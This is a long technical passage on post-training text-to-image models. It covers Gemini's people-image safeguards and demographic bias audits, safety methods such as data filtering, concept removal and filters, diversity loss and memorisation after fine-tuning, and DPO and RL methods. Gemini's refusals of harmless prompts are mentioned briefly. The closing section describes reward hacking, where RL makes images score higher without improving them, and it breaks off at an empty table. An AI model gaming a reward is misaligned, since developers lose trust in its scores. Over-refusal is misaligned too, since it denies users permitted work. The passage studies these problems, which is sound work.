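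Gemini resumed generating pictures of people in August 2024 with a new generator, Imagen 3, at first for paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad outputs. This description suggests Google had widened its tests but doesn't explain the technical improvements. NBC Los Angeles reported that the new version would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google therefore reduced some of the risk by narrowing what the product would draw.

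### What newer models draw by default

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested the late January 2026 versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Both companies have since released newer generators. He ran each of four neutral prompts 400 times on each model and used software to classify the faces. The table gives the percentage of women.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
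|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5 | 0.8 |
| "a person" | 99.0 | 36.2 |
| "an individual" | 89.8 | 8.0 |
| "someone" | 99.5 | 72.5 |

The software classed about 96 per cent of the people in Gemini's images and 97 per cent of those in GPT Image's as white. Two years after Raghavan's statement, this was far from the range of people he described. However, Balestri used Gemini through Google's programming interface, and the app may add its own instructions.

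GPT Image's overall figure of 29 per cent women combines one prompt that almost never produced a woman with another that usually did. The same model could have looked balanced if the prompts had used different synonyms. The race figures may also overstate how alike the people were, since direct measurements of skin colour varied more in Gemini's pictures than the race labels suggest, though Balestri notes that make-up and lighting affect those measurements.

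Results from other recent tests are more consistent for skin tone than for gender. *BAFIS* (2026) found a significant bias toward white skin in every model it tested, with both English and German prompts, but the gender balance varied by model. The models did not exaggerate the gender gaps between occupations found in German employment statistics. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found that images of doctors and athletes showed mostly men, images of nurses showed mostly women, and light skin dominated in most of the 12 occupations tested. It used only ten images per occupation for each model.

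Asking for diversity in the prompt works better with some models than others. In a pilot study of five occupations, *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) found that such requests made the people in images from Google's Imagen 4 much more varied, but had only a small effect on DALL-E 3. Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, replacing one uniform group with another.

None of these tests compares a model before and after fine-tuning, so they can't show whether SFT failed to change the defaults or the developers never tried to use it for that. They do show that a skewed default can remain after everything a large company does before release.

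### Four ways to keep content out

For safety, SFT is one of several methods, and each acts at a different point.

| Method | What it changes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing material before pre-training | What the model can learn | The model never sees the material | Slow and expensive to revise |
| Fine-tuning toward harmless images | What the model draws for risky prompts | Still gives the user a picture | Covers only prompts similar to the examples |
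| Fine-tuning to remove a concept | The link between a concept and its image | Aims at one thing and can leave most others alone | Often incomplete |
| Filters on prompts and images | Which requests and results get through | Quick to update | Absent if someone runs the weights alone |

Removing material before pre-training is the most thorough method in principle. Black Forest Labs (2026), the company behind the FLUX models, filters several categories of nude and pornographic material from its pre-training data and works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, to remove known images of child sexual abuse. The company says that removing only illegal images would not be enough, because a model can combine features that are lawful separately into an unlawful image. However, a broad filter for nudity can also remove medical illustrations and classical paintings. If the filter proves too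 strict or too lax, the developer has to repeat the pre-training to correct it fully.

Fine-tuning toward harmless images uses the ordinary denoising loss. The developer pairs a prompt such as "a kitchen after a murder" with a picture of an untidy kitchen without blood, which teaches the model to replace bloody images with harmless ones for similar prompts. Merely leaving bloody pictures out of the fine-tuning set does much less, because the model may still retain what it learned about blood in pre-training.

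To remove a concept, the developer changes the training target rather than the training images. In one approach, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model and trains the new version so that its prediction for "a kitchen floor covered in blood" matches the copy's prediction for "a kitchen floor". The word "blood" then loses its effect. Black Forest Labs describes several rounds of targeted fine-tuning that suppress certain concepts, whether the user starts from text or supplies an image. In tests, removal by fine-tuning has been incomplete and reversible.

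A filter can respond to the actual request and picture, which no training set can fully anticipate. But it can also block harmless content or let harmful content through. Gemini refused harmless prompts, and Titan's customers complained of similar refusals. These cases show that developers need to spell out the exceptions to a safety goal as much as those to a diversity goal.

### Layers, and what they hide

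Each method has gaps, so developers combine them. Black Forest Labs' *Responsible AI Development Policy* describes filtering the data, evaluating the model after pre-training, training it further to reduce any unsafe behaviour found, and then releasing it with rules for its use.

One reason to combine fine-tuning with an output filter is that fewer harmful images get through. Suppose a model would draw something harmful for 900 of 1,000 bad requests, and fine-tuning cuts this to 100. A filter that misses one in ten harmful images would let through 90 without fine-tuning and 10 with it. This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. If the remaining 100 images are unusual ones that are also harder for the filter to detect, it might miss half of them and let through 50. This is likely when the developer uses the same classifier to choose the training images and check the outputs,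 so the safeguards work best together when they rely on different evidence.

One objection to filters and prompt rewriters is that they hide what the model has learned. When a filter catches nearly everything, the developer has less reason to check whether the fine-tuning worked. This matters when someone uses the model without its filters. On its page for one of the smaller FLUX models, *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, NVIDIA tells users to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls themselves. If a user ignores that advice, the weights are the only protection left. Similarly, a prompt rewriter that adds "of various ethnicities" can hide the fact that the model still generates almost entirely white people by default.

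Outsiders could not switch off Amazon's filters, which limits what they can learn from its published safety and gender figures. This is a reason to publish results for the model alone alongside those for the finished service, but not a reason to remove any layer of the service.

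## What gets worse when a model is fine-tuned toward one goal?

Fine-tuning on chosen images changes weights that the model also uses to generate all other images. The denoising loss rewards a closer match to the chosen images but has no term for preserving variety, rare subjects or abilities that those images don't exercise. Developers often mention that these get worse but seldom measure the decline. Meta's 2023 sticker generator was one of the few projects to publish figures for each stage of fine-tuning.

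### Style against prompt following in Meta's stickers

In *Text-to-Sticker*, Sinha, Sun and colleagues (2023) started with a small version of Emu and a prompt that design experts had worded to get the right cartoon style. The stickers had that style, but they showed similar subjects in similar poses, and 24 per cent didn't match their prompts. The team thinks this was partly because Emu had already gone through SFT on a small, high-quality dataset.

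The team then fine-tuned the model on three sets of images:

1. The domain set had 21 million sticker-like pictures, which the team found through hashtags. They came in many styles, with loosely matching captions.
2. The prompt set had stickers that the model generated after training on the domain set. Raters kept those that looked good and matched their prompts.
3. The style set had 4,235 stickers that design experts picked from the original Emu's outputs.

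To measure diversity, the team generated two stickers per prompt and computed LPIPS, a distance between two images based on a network's visual features. To measure style, it computed the Fréchet distance between the generated stickers and about 4,150 others that the same experts had picked. For prompt following, the team used 300 difficult prompts with ten images per prompt, and three raters judged each image.

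| Training data, in order | Distance from target style (lower is better) | Diversity | Images that match the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Emu with the style prompt) | 168 | 0.469 | 76.0% |
| Domain | 797 | 0.696 | 82.4% |
| Domain, prompt | 374 | 0.570 | 91.1% |
| Domain, style | 265 | 0.458 | 74.3% |
| Domain, prompt, style | 301 | 0.466 | 85.3% |
| Domain, style, prompt | 457 | 0.397 | 79.8% |
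| Domain, then prompt and style together | 291 | 0.541 | 88.3% |

The original Emu scores best on style partly because the experts picked the test stickers from its outputs.

Style training after prompt training brought the stickers closer to the target style but lowered prompt following by 5.8 points and the diversity score by 18 per cent. Much of the drop in prompt following may come from the training data. The original Emu was bad at drawing several subjects together, so the style set contained only stickers of single subjects, and the model got no practice with prompts like "a cat playing with a giraffe". Style and prompt following might conflict less if the experts had good stickers of several subjects together to choose from.

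The order of training also mattered. When style training came first, the team had to build the prompt set from a model whose outputs had already become less varied, and diversity ended at 0.397, the lowest in the table. Sinha and colleagues had a similar problem when they collected images directly from the original Emu. Those images varied little, and fine-tuning on them reduced diversity further.

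The best compromise, which the team calls Style Tailoring, trains the model on the prompt set at the noisiest 100 of the 1,000 noise levels and on the style set at the other 900. It uses the prompt set at the noisiest levels because the model determines a picture's content there. Compared with training on the two sets in turn, this improved prompt following, diversity and style, but the share of images that passed a visual quality check fell from 75.1 to 74.3 per cent. Prompt following was still 2.8 points below its level before any style training.

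Changing the cut-off improves some results and worsens others. In a separate comparison, training the noisiest 400 levels on the prompt set raised diversity from 0.517 to 0.567 but moved the stickers away from the target style. Training only 50 levels on the prompt set lowered prompt following from 76 to 70 per cent. The scores in this comparison differ from those in the table even for the same cut-off.

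The paper reports headline gains of 14 per cent in visual quality, 16.2 per cent in prompt following and 15.3 per cent in diversity, all relative to the original Emu with the style prompt. In percentage points, quality rose by 9.1 (from 65.2 to 74.3 per cent) and prompt following by 12.3. The gain in diversity came entirely from training on the domain set, and later training reversed more than half of it.

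### Does longer fine-tuning collapse diversity?

Wu and colleagues claim in their survey of visual generation that as SFT deepens, diversity collapses toward the most frequent patterns in the training data, and the pictures become sharper but more conventional.

The passage cites no study for the collapse. It cites two reports, *Z-Image* and the *LongCat-Image Technical Report*, only as examples of teams that average the weights of several models to limit the problem. Both teams do describe narrowing. Z-Image's developers say that SFT shifts their model from maximising diversity to maximising quality, and LongCat-Image's developers describe a "narrowed state space" after SFT or reinforcement learning. Neither description comes with a measurement of diversity before and after SFT.

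The survey's theoretical explanation also looks doubtful. It says that SFT minimises a reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose 90 per cent of the kitchens in a fine-tuning set are white and 10 per cent are wooden, but the model draws only white ones:

from data to model: 0.9 × log(0.9 / 1) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0) = infinite

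from model to data (reverse): 1 × log(1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.11

The denoising loss is closer to the data-to-model version than to the reverse version, which barely penalises a model for leaving out wooden kitchens. It approximately minimises the average of −log p over the training images, and that average becomes huge if the model gives almost no probability to some of them. A flexible network that learned this set well should therefore still draw wooden kitchens about 10 per cent of the time.

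A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuning set is usually narrower than the pre-training set, as in the toy example of dull and vivid pictures, and the model reproduces the narrower mix. If so, the loss of diversity should depend on how broad the set is. Studies of language models, which SFT also trains to make example outputs more likely, suggest that it does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two versions of a model that went through the same three types of training. SFT removed 62 per cent of the base model's diversity in one version and 38 per cent in the other. The version that lost more had learned from the answers of two teacher models, which the study suggests were too alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that SFT has no built-in bias toward collapse and can raise or lower diversity to bring it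 closer to the target.

When Meta fine-tuned its sticker model on a domain set of 21 million images, the diversity score rose from 0.469 to 0.696, though some of the increase came from uneven quality and a mixture of drawing styles. Other teams might call a stage with that many images continued training rather than fine-tuning.

Startsev and colleagues report "no observable loss" of diversity after fine-tuning on Alchemist's 3,350 images. They cite sample images from before and after fine-tuning, and a comparison of datasets of different sizes. For that comparison, however, they report only how often people preferred one model's images, and a rater who sees one image from each model can't tell whether either model would produce the same image again.

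Their Fréchet distances don't settle the matter either, because a model that always drew the same kitchen, beach and dog could still produce a varied set of images. The survey's claim therefore rests on a theoretical argument, and Alchemist's on inspection of samples. Both claims could be partly right, since a short fine-tuning run on varied images should narrow the outputs less than a long run on uniform ones.

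Three papers use better measures of diversity, any of which developers could apply to the checkpoints just before and after SFT. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) uses the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains, to compare a base model with versions trained with reinforcement learning. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) generates eight images per prompt and reports a score of this kind, from 1 if they are all the same to 8 if they are all completely different. A set of two completely different kitchens, each repeated four times, would score 2. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) averages LPIPS and two other distances over pairs of images from finished models.

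### Narrowing that the developer didn't want

A lower diversity score can reflect an improvement. If a base model sometimes draws blurred or warped kitchens and SFT stops this, its outputs become more alike in a way the developer intended. The same training might remove small kitchens, old people or winter light, although nobody decided to exclude them. LPIPS can't distinguish between these changes because it measures only how much two images differ.

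To separate them, a developer can list the properties it wants to narrow and those it wants to preserve, then count each one before and after fine-tuning. In this invented example, the model draws 100 portraits of "a happy person":

| Property | Before SFT | After SFT | Did the developer want the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred or distorted face | 20 | 3 | Yes |
| Person looks over 60 | 22 | 6 | No |
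| Plain studio background | 30 | 75 | No |

There is some evidence that the range of ages a model draws can narrow. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compares faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5. The newer version's faces look more polished, but they are younger and vary less in age, for both men and women. When the prompt asks for a happy person, the newer version tends to draw someone young and sleek as well as smiling. The two versions differ in architecture and pre-training as well as any fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show how much SFT contributed.

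Selecting training images by predicted attractiveness could cause this kind of narrowing. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audits the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which developers widely use for this selection. The scores used to train the predictor came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. LongCat-Image's developers discard every image that the predictor scores below 4.5. They describe this threshold as a compromise between quality and diversity, but even a low threshold disproportionately removes the kinds of picture that the predictor undervalues.

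Training a model to produce polished images can also make it ignore what the user asked for. *Position* (2025), a paper on aesthetic alignment, reports that generators ignore explicit requests for unconventional images and return conventionally beautiful ones. Someone who wants a harsh, ugly portrait for an anti-war poster would then get an attractive but unsuitable picture. The paper's evidence covers aesthetic training in general, including reward models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of SFT. *ReNFT* (2026) describes a recurring colour tone and a tendency to show single female subjects after reward training.

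Training on images from other generators can also produce a uniform look. LongCat-Image's developers found that even a small share of AI-generated training images gave their model's pictures a "plastic" or "greasy" texture, so they removed such images from both the pre-training and continued-training data. For SFT, however, they mixed in generated images that people had checked by hand, because the images' consistent style helped the model learn human preferences quickly. That consistency helps the model reach a chosen look but gives it fewer looks to learn from.

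### Memorised training images

A model has memorised a training image when it can reproduce that image exactly or almost exactly. If only one picture in the fine-tuning set matches a caption, the model gets the lowest loss for that caption by predicting that picture at every noise level. A large web collection has many pictures for "a kitchen", but a fine-tuning set of a few thousand may have only one for "a farmhouse kitchen with a blue stove and a sleeping dog".

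Training on a small set also repeats each picture many times, as with Emu and Alchemist. Meta's sticker team trained for style with 3,000 steps of 256 images, so the model processed each of the 4,235 stickers about 180 times.

Repetition makes memorisation more likely but doesn't prove that memorisation happened. Sinha and colleagues mention overfitting but don't report how often their model produced near-copies. These projects therefore don't show how much models memorise during SFT on small sets.

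The usual tests wouldn't reveal copying, because a near-copy of an excellent photograph would probably win a side-by-side test for visual appeal and fidelity. It would still fail a goal such as AWS's, that its models create new images rather than imitate existing works. To look for copies, a developer can give the model captions from the fine-tuning set and compare the results with the training images. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* uses a copy-detection network to compare a model's outputs with one another, and the same network could compare the outputs with the training set. The developer can also check whether the loss is much lower on the fine-tuning images than on similar images the model wasn't trained on.

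### Forgotten subjects

An image model uses the same weights for every subject, so fine-tuning that improves its pictures of kitchens and portraits can worsen its pictures of clay ovens or rare birds. If the fine-tuning set has no pictures of these, no error signal corrects the damage. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. Startsev and colleagues note that public fine-tuning sets for a single domain, such as anime, typically improve that domain but weaken the model's broader abilities.

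Z-Image's developers try to prevent this by showing the model samples with rare subjects or styles more often and samples with common ones less often. They estimate how rare the concepts in each sample are using BM25, a standard text-search formula. They write that this preserves the semantic diversity of the pre-trained model, but their account of supervised fine-tuning gives no measurements.

Rebalancing the fine-tuning set by category protects variety between subjects better than variety within one subject. If every clay oven in the set appears in warm evening light, the model may stop generating clay ovens in midday light.

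LongCat-Image's developers built their image-editing model from the checkpoint before SFT because they thought later versions would learn new editing tasks less well. They also released this checkpoint, which is more adaptable than the finished model, for others to fine-tune. While training the editing model, they kept training it to generate images from text so that it wouldn't forget how. Z-Image's developers did something similar and recommend about four text-to-image examples for every editing example.

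Fine-tuning can also fail to change how a model draws rare subjects. Meta's sticker generator sometimes produced a photorealistic picture when a prompt named something extremely rare, apparently because it still drew those subjects as it had before fine-tuning.

### Beauty against prompt following in Seedream 2.0

*Seedream 2.0* (2025), a report on ByteDance's image generator, describes a conflict between two goals. In SFT, the team used a small number of carefully collected images to make the model's pictures more artistic. They trained a captioning model to describe beauty and artistry, with several rounds of human correction, and gave each image a style label and finer labels for aesthetic qualities.

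According to the team, the training made the pictures substantially more artistic, but it also "inevitably degrades" how well they match their prompts. The report doesn't explain why. One possible cause is that a small artistic set covers few combinations of objects, as with the single-subject stickers. Another is that captions often describe artistic pictures only loosely. A caption about melancholy and soft light, for example, leaves out much of what the picture shows.

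To limit the damage, the team developed an algorithm that resamples the data, changing how often the model sees different examples. The report says this preserves prompt following while still improving how the images look, but doesn't describe the algorithm's rule for resampling.

ByteDance's team also added model-generated images, labelled as "negative samples", to make the outputs look more natural by teaching the model to tell real images from generated ones. Without the label, the denoising loss would teach the model to imitate the generated images. If the label is part of the input, it can work like a style tag, and the model can avoid the artificial look when the tag is absent. LongCat-Image's developers instead used generated images in SFT as examples to imitate.

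The account of SFT has no figures for the artistic gain, the loss of prompt following, or the effects of resampling and the negative samples, so readers can't tell whether SFT lowered prompt following by one point or ten, or how much of that loss resampling recovered.

The report does give figures for other parts of the system. Rewriting users' prompts improved the look of the pictures by 30 per cent and their match to the prompt by 5 per cent. In tests with English prompts, experts ranked the finished model first among its competitors for correct structure and second for both prompt following and looks. That model had also gone through preference training aimed partly at prompt following, so the rankings don't show that resampling solved the problem in SFT.

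### What the remedies cost

**Stopping early** leaves the weights closer to the base model, which limits narrowing, memorisation and forgetting. Meta's sticker team stopped its style training after 3,000 steps, while the learning rate was still warming up, because the results were best then and the model overfitted less. Stopping early also means giving up some progress toward the goal. Training stops for every subject at once, but the model may have learned the new look for portraits well before it has learned it for diagrams.

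**Mixing in earlier data** helps a model retain what it learned earlier. In the continued training before SFT, ByteDance combined millions of hand-picked images with a larger number from pre-training so that the model wouldn't overfit the hand-picked ones. But the earlier images can bring back the faults that fine-tuning was meant to remove. Suppose a fifth of the training images come from the old mixture, in which 70 per cent of pictures are dull, and the other four-fifths are all vivid. A model that reproduces this mix will draw dull pictures 14 per cent of the time. ByteDance reduced this problem by taking only high-quality images from the pre-training data, though this also gives up some of the variety the old data could have preserved.

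**Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models** evens out their weaknesses. Z-Image's developers combined versions that leaned toward different abilities, such as strict prompt following or attractive rendering, and report that the average was more stable than any single version. This takes several training runs instead of one, and the averaged model may be weaker than a specialised model at the specialised task. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model, calls merging "a coarse operation" and describes significant improvements from a little more SFT afterwards.

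Averaging is also a poor way to restore diversity that every version has lost. If all the versions were trained on sets with few old people, their average will probably draw few old people too. Including the base model could help more. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) describes language models that take some layers from a base model and the rest from its aligned version. Almost all of them gave outputs with more varied meanings than the aligned model did. Doing the same with an image generator would probably also bring back some of the base model's uglier pictures.

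With adapters such as LoRA, the developer can remove the change or apply it at reduced strength. Removing the adapter reverses the forgetting, but while it is on, the model can still forget or produce a narrower range of images. Training fewer weights may also limit how much the model learns. Sinha and colleagues got their best results at every stage by fine-tuning the whole denoising network.

Developers can also **vary the prompts** without changing the weights. Meta's sticker generator had an optional language model that could turn "love" into "a wide-eyed puppy holding a heart". Rewriting prompts this way raised the diversity score from 0.541 to 0.61, and people found the results more varied in 67 per cent of comparisons and less varied in 19 per cent, with no loss of prompt following. It works well for short, vague requests but helps less when the user has already described the scene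 in detail, because the language model can add little and the variety has to come from the generator.

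## When do developers add preference training to fine-tuning?

Developers usually add preference training after SFT, once the model can draw good pictures but doesn't do so reliably. At that stage, it is often easier for people to pick out the worse of the model's own pictures than to find new pictures that are better than all of them. SFT can't use these judgements directly because it only trains the model to imitate images.

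### What a comparison adds

Suppose a model draws "two red cups left of a blue plate" twice, once correctly and once with three cups. SFT on the correct picture makes everything in it more likely, including the tablecloth and the lighting. If both pictures have the same tablecloth and lighting, preference training on the pair singles out the number of cups. Real pairs differ in many ways, but over thousands of pairs the accidental differences tend to cancel out.

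Training with scores can also raise a model's quality above that of a fixed training set. Suppose a model's pictures of kitchens score between 2 and 8 out of 10. Fine-tuning on the best ones moves the model toward 8. If the improved model then draws new kitchens, a few may score 9, and training on those can raise the quality again. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) argue similarly in *DPOK* that training a model to imitate its own samples keeps it within the range of pictures it could already draw, while repeated sampling and scoring can lead it to pictures it almost never drew before.

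Fine-tuning a model on photographs better than anything it generates would also raise the quality of its images, as in Emu. But such photographs become harder to find as models improve.

### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of images for the same prompt, a winner and a loser, and needs no separate reward model. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* gives a version for flow models:

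loss = average of −log σ(−β × (gap of the model − gap of the reference))

Each gap is the squared denoising error on the winner minus that on the loser. The reference is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in the gap. The loss falls when the model's error on the winner shrinks relative to its error on the loser.

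In this invented example, the reference has an error of 100 on both images, and β is 0.05, the value the ERNIE Team used.

| Model | Error on winner | Error on loser | Gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.69 |
| After useful training | 90 | 110 | −20 | 0.31 |
| After harmful training | 130 | 170 | −40 | 0.13 |

The harmful case has the lowest loss, even though the model has become worse at predicting the winner. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that, in practice, ordinary DPO drifts toward oversaturated or distorted images as training continues, and the error on the winners can keep rising while the gap between winners and losers widens.

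To prevent this, the ERNIE Team adds two terms to the loss, 0.35 times the error on the winner and 0.15 times the error on the loser. In the example, the total loss is then 50.7 before training, 48.3 after useful training and 71.1 after harmful training, so harmful training no longer lowers the loss.

With these settings, one extra unit of error on the losing image lowers the DPO loss by at most 0.05 but raises the added term by 0.15. If both parts measure the error on the same scale, as the published formula implies, training never pushes the model away from the losing image. The model learns to imitate both images, with more weight on the winner, which is close to SFT with graded weights. This wouldn't apply if the team's code scales the two parts differently, which it may.

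### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning (RL) scores images that the model has just drawn. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) sets out the usual objective, which in simplified form is to maximise

average of [R(image, prompt) − β × drift]

R is the reward, a score for the finished image given its prompt. Drift is the KL divergence between the model in training and a frozen copy of it from before RL, summed over the denoising steps. β sets how much the developer penalises drift, and at β = 0 the objective is the reward alone.

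Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, train a flow model toward this objective in five steps:

1. The model draws 24 images for one prompt. The program adds a little random noise at every denoising step, because otherwise the starting noise would determine the whole path to the image.
2. A reward model or a fixed rule scores each image.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. The result is the image's advantage.
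4. Training makes the denoising steps that led to images with positive advantages more likely, and those that led to images with negative advantages less likely.
5. The updated model draws the next group.

For counting, their rule gives a reward of 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested. If the prompt is "two red cups" and four pictures show 2, 3, 1 and 4 cups, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training moves the model toward the picture with two cups and away from the one with four.

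Another method calculates how a small change in the image would change the score, and adjusts the weights to raise it. *DreamLite* (2026), a report on a small model for phones and similar devices, describes using the preference model HPSv3 this way. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiffusionNFT* that this approach requires a score that changes smoothly with the image, and that its memory use restricts training to the less noisy denoising steps.

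Zheng and colleagues instead keep the denoising loss but change how it applies to bad images. For a good image, the loss trains the new model's prediction to match the target as usual. For a bad image, it uses a mirrored prediction, which in the simplest version is twice the old model's prediction minus the new one's. Fitting the mirrored prediction to the bad image moves the new model's own prediction away from that image.

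In the toy world of dull pictures (−1) and vivid ones (+1), the old model's best guess at full noise is −0.4. If vivid pictures count as good and dull ones as bad, the loss is

0.3 × (g − 1)² + 0.7 × (−0.8 − g + 1)²

and its lowest point is at g = +0.44. Unlike the ordinary loss with a large negative weight on the dull pictures, this one always has a lowest point, because both terms are squares with positive weights.

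### SFT and RL on the model's own images

In 2023, Fan and colleagues compared SFT with RL on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of four short prompts, which tested colour, counting, location and combining two animals. The counting prompt, for example, described four wolves in a park. For SFT, the original model generated 20,000 images, and the researchers weighted each by its ImageReward score. RL used the same number of images, but the model generated them during training. Both methods included a penalty for drifting from the original model.

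Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) both raised the average ImageReward score on the training prompts, and RL raised it more. The SFT model often drew oversaturated pictures, and the predicted attractiveness of its pictures was sometimes lower than that of the original model's. Eight people then compared sets of four images from the two fine-tuned models. On average, they preferred the RL model's sets for both prompt following and image quality.

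The human test is better evidence than the ImageReward scores because RL had trained directly on ImageReward. But a product must handle many prompts, and this test used a model trained on only one. Fan and colleagues also applied RL to larger sets of prompts, which raised the average ImageReward score from 0.22 to 0.55 with 104 prompts and from 0.13 to 0.58 with 183. They did not compare these models with an SFT model.

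Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model. Each method drew images in groups of the same size and differed in what it learned from them:

- SFT trained on the highest-scoring image in each group.
- Reward-weighted training used all the images, with more weight on those that scored higher.
- DPO used the highest-scoring image as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser.
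- RL used every image's advantage.

RL performed best by a wide margin, both with PickScore as the reward and with GenEval's automatic check. SFT and DPO improved over time, but reward-weighted training didn't. DPO did better when the model generating its training images was updated to the current version every 40 steps. That version of DPO came second overall, which suggests that RL's advantage comes partly from training on images from a recent version of the model.

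When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of their loss that learns from bad images, leaving only the good examples, rewards collapsed almost at once. They note that training only on good answers remains a strong baseline for language models. Liu and colleagues' SFT also kept improving, and the difference may come from the set-up. Zheng and colleagues started without classifier-free guidance, so the model's first images were poor, and their method learned from all the images in each group, not only the best one.

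This starting point also inflates their headline result, a rise in GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 training steps. The same model scored 0.63 before training when run with ordinary guidance.

In all three studies, SFT trained the model on its own images, which is a poor substitute for Emu's SFT on photographs that were much better than the base model's pictures. The results show that a developer who has only the model's own images and a way to score them should probably use RL, but they provide little evidence about what a developer with 2,000 excellent photographs should do.

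### When the winning images are worse than the model's own

Other studies fine-tune on images from several models, using Pick-a-Pic v2, a set of 851,293 image pairs in which people chose the image they preferred. According to *Linear-DPO* (2026), early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL made the images. For SFT, researchers train only on the preferred images. Diffusion-DPO, Wallace and colleagues' adaptation of DPO to diffusion models, trains on both images in each pair.

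*SUDO* (2025) reports that SFT raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's CLIPScore by 1.17 points, compared with 0.61 for DPO. SFT was also far ahead on ImageReward, at 45.03 compared with 4.13. For SDXL, however, SFT "substantially degrades" the base model. According to *SUDO*, the likely reason is that the Pick-a-Pic images are much better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's outputs but not clearly better than SDXL's. *InPO* (2025) calls the Pick-a-Pic images inferior to SDXL's outputs, but reports that Diffusion-DPO improved both models.

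*ToPO* (2026) gives scores for two versions of SDXL on 500 prompts:

| Score | SFT on winning images | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 21.48 | 22.26 |
| HPS version 2 | 0.283 | 0.301 |
| ImageReward | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Predicted attractiveness | 5.35 | 5.37 |
| CLIPScore | 28.5 | 29.0 |

DPO can improve a model with images worse than the model's own because it trains on the difference between the winner and loser in each pair. Suppose SDXL's images average 7 out of 10 for quality, the winners average 6 and the losers 4. SFT on the winners would pull the model down toward 6. With DPO, the model can learn what separates a 6 from a 4, such as better-formed hands, and apply it to images that already average 7.

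These comparisons use automatic scores, and PickScore comes from the same project as the training pairs. The pattern still makes sense, because it depends on how good the training images are relative to the model's own. For the weaker model, imitating better pictures worked at least as well as DPO on the two scores that *SUDO* compares. So these experiments show that SFT needs examples better than the model's usual output, not that training on comparisons is better than training on examples in general.

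None of these studies compares preference training with SFT on a small, expertly chosen set. A developer could do so by training three copies of one base model: one with SFT on excellent photographs, one with preference training, and one with both. People who had no part in choosing the photographs or training the reward model would then judge the results.

### Why SFT usually comes first

The developers of four recent models that follow the usual order, with preference training after SFT, give similar reasons for adding it.

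| Model | Training after SFT | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-Image | DPO, then training of a faster copy | To match human aesthetic preferences |
| Wan-Image | RL in separate domains | The model still doesn't meet users' expectations consistently |
| DreamLite | Training on the gradient of a reward model | To match human preferences more closely |
| Swift-Image | RL on several specialised copies, then merging them | Supervised training doesn't directly optimise preferences |

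*Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models*, the August 2026 report on Swift-Image, makes the fullest case for adding preference training. SFT gives the model broad abilities, but its loss doesn't directly reward realism, precise instruction following or consistency with a reference image. After RL, the model's average score on five image-editing benchmarks rose from 3.98 to 4.16 out of 5. This before-and-after comparison covers only editing, and it doesn't show whether more SFT on better data could have produced the same gain.

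*FAIL* (2026) likewise argues that SFT on curated images often misses finer human preferences. This is plausible partly because a prompt like "a kitchen" has many good answers, and a fine-tuning set includes a few of them without showing which of two acceptable pictures people would prefer.

SFT still makes the later training easier. In RL, the model learns only from images it generates, so some of them must be good from the start. Suppose a model draws the right number of cups in 1 per cent of its images, and the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for an incorrect one. A group of 24 images has only a 21 per cent chance of including a correct one. If all 24 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about cups from that group. If SFT raises the success rate to 20 per cent, more than 99 per cent of groups will include a correct image.

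Developers of video generators also say that later training depends on SFT. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) uses SFT to remove the most frequent and severe failures, so that later training has a stable starting point. *TeleBoost* (2026) reports that RL and preference training are highly sensitive to the quality of the model that SFT produces. Neither passage gives a measurement, but the ReasonGen-R1 experiment found that the system scored higher with SFT before RL.

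SFT isn't always necessary before RL. Liu and colleagues applied RL directly to the public release of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, as did Zheng and colleagues, and both groups got large gains. However, the model's developers may have fine-tuned it before release.

The starting point also influences the final model through the drift penalty, which compares the model with its state before RL. If SFT has made nearly every kitchen large and sunlit, the penalty discourages RL from changing that. During RL, a model could also earn high rewards by reproducing images it memorised during SFT, so Wan-Image's developers use separate prompts for the two stages.

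### Higher scores, worse pictures

A reward only approximates the developer's goal, so RL can train a model to make images that score higher without being better. Researchers call this reward hacking. To measure it, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's automatic check, with and without the drift penalty, then used other models to score each version's images on a separate set of varied prompts.

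| Model | GenEval | Predicted attractiveness | Technical quality | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
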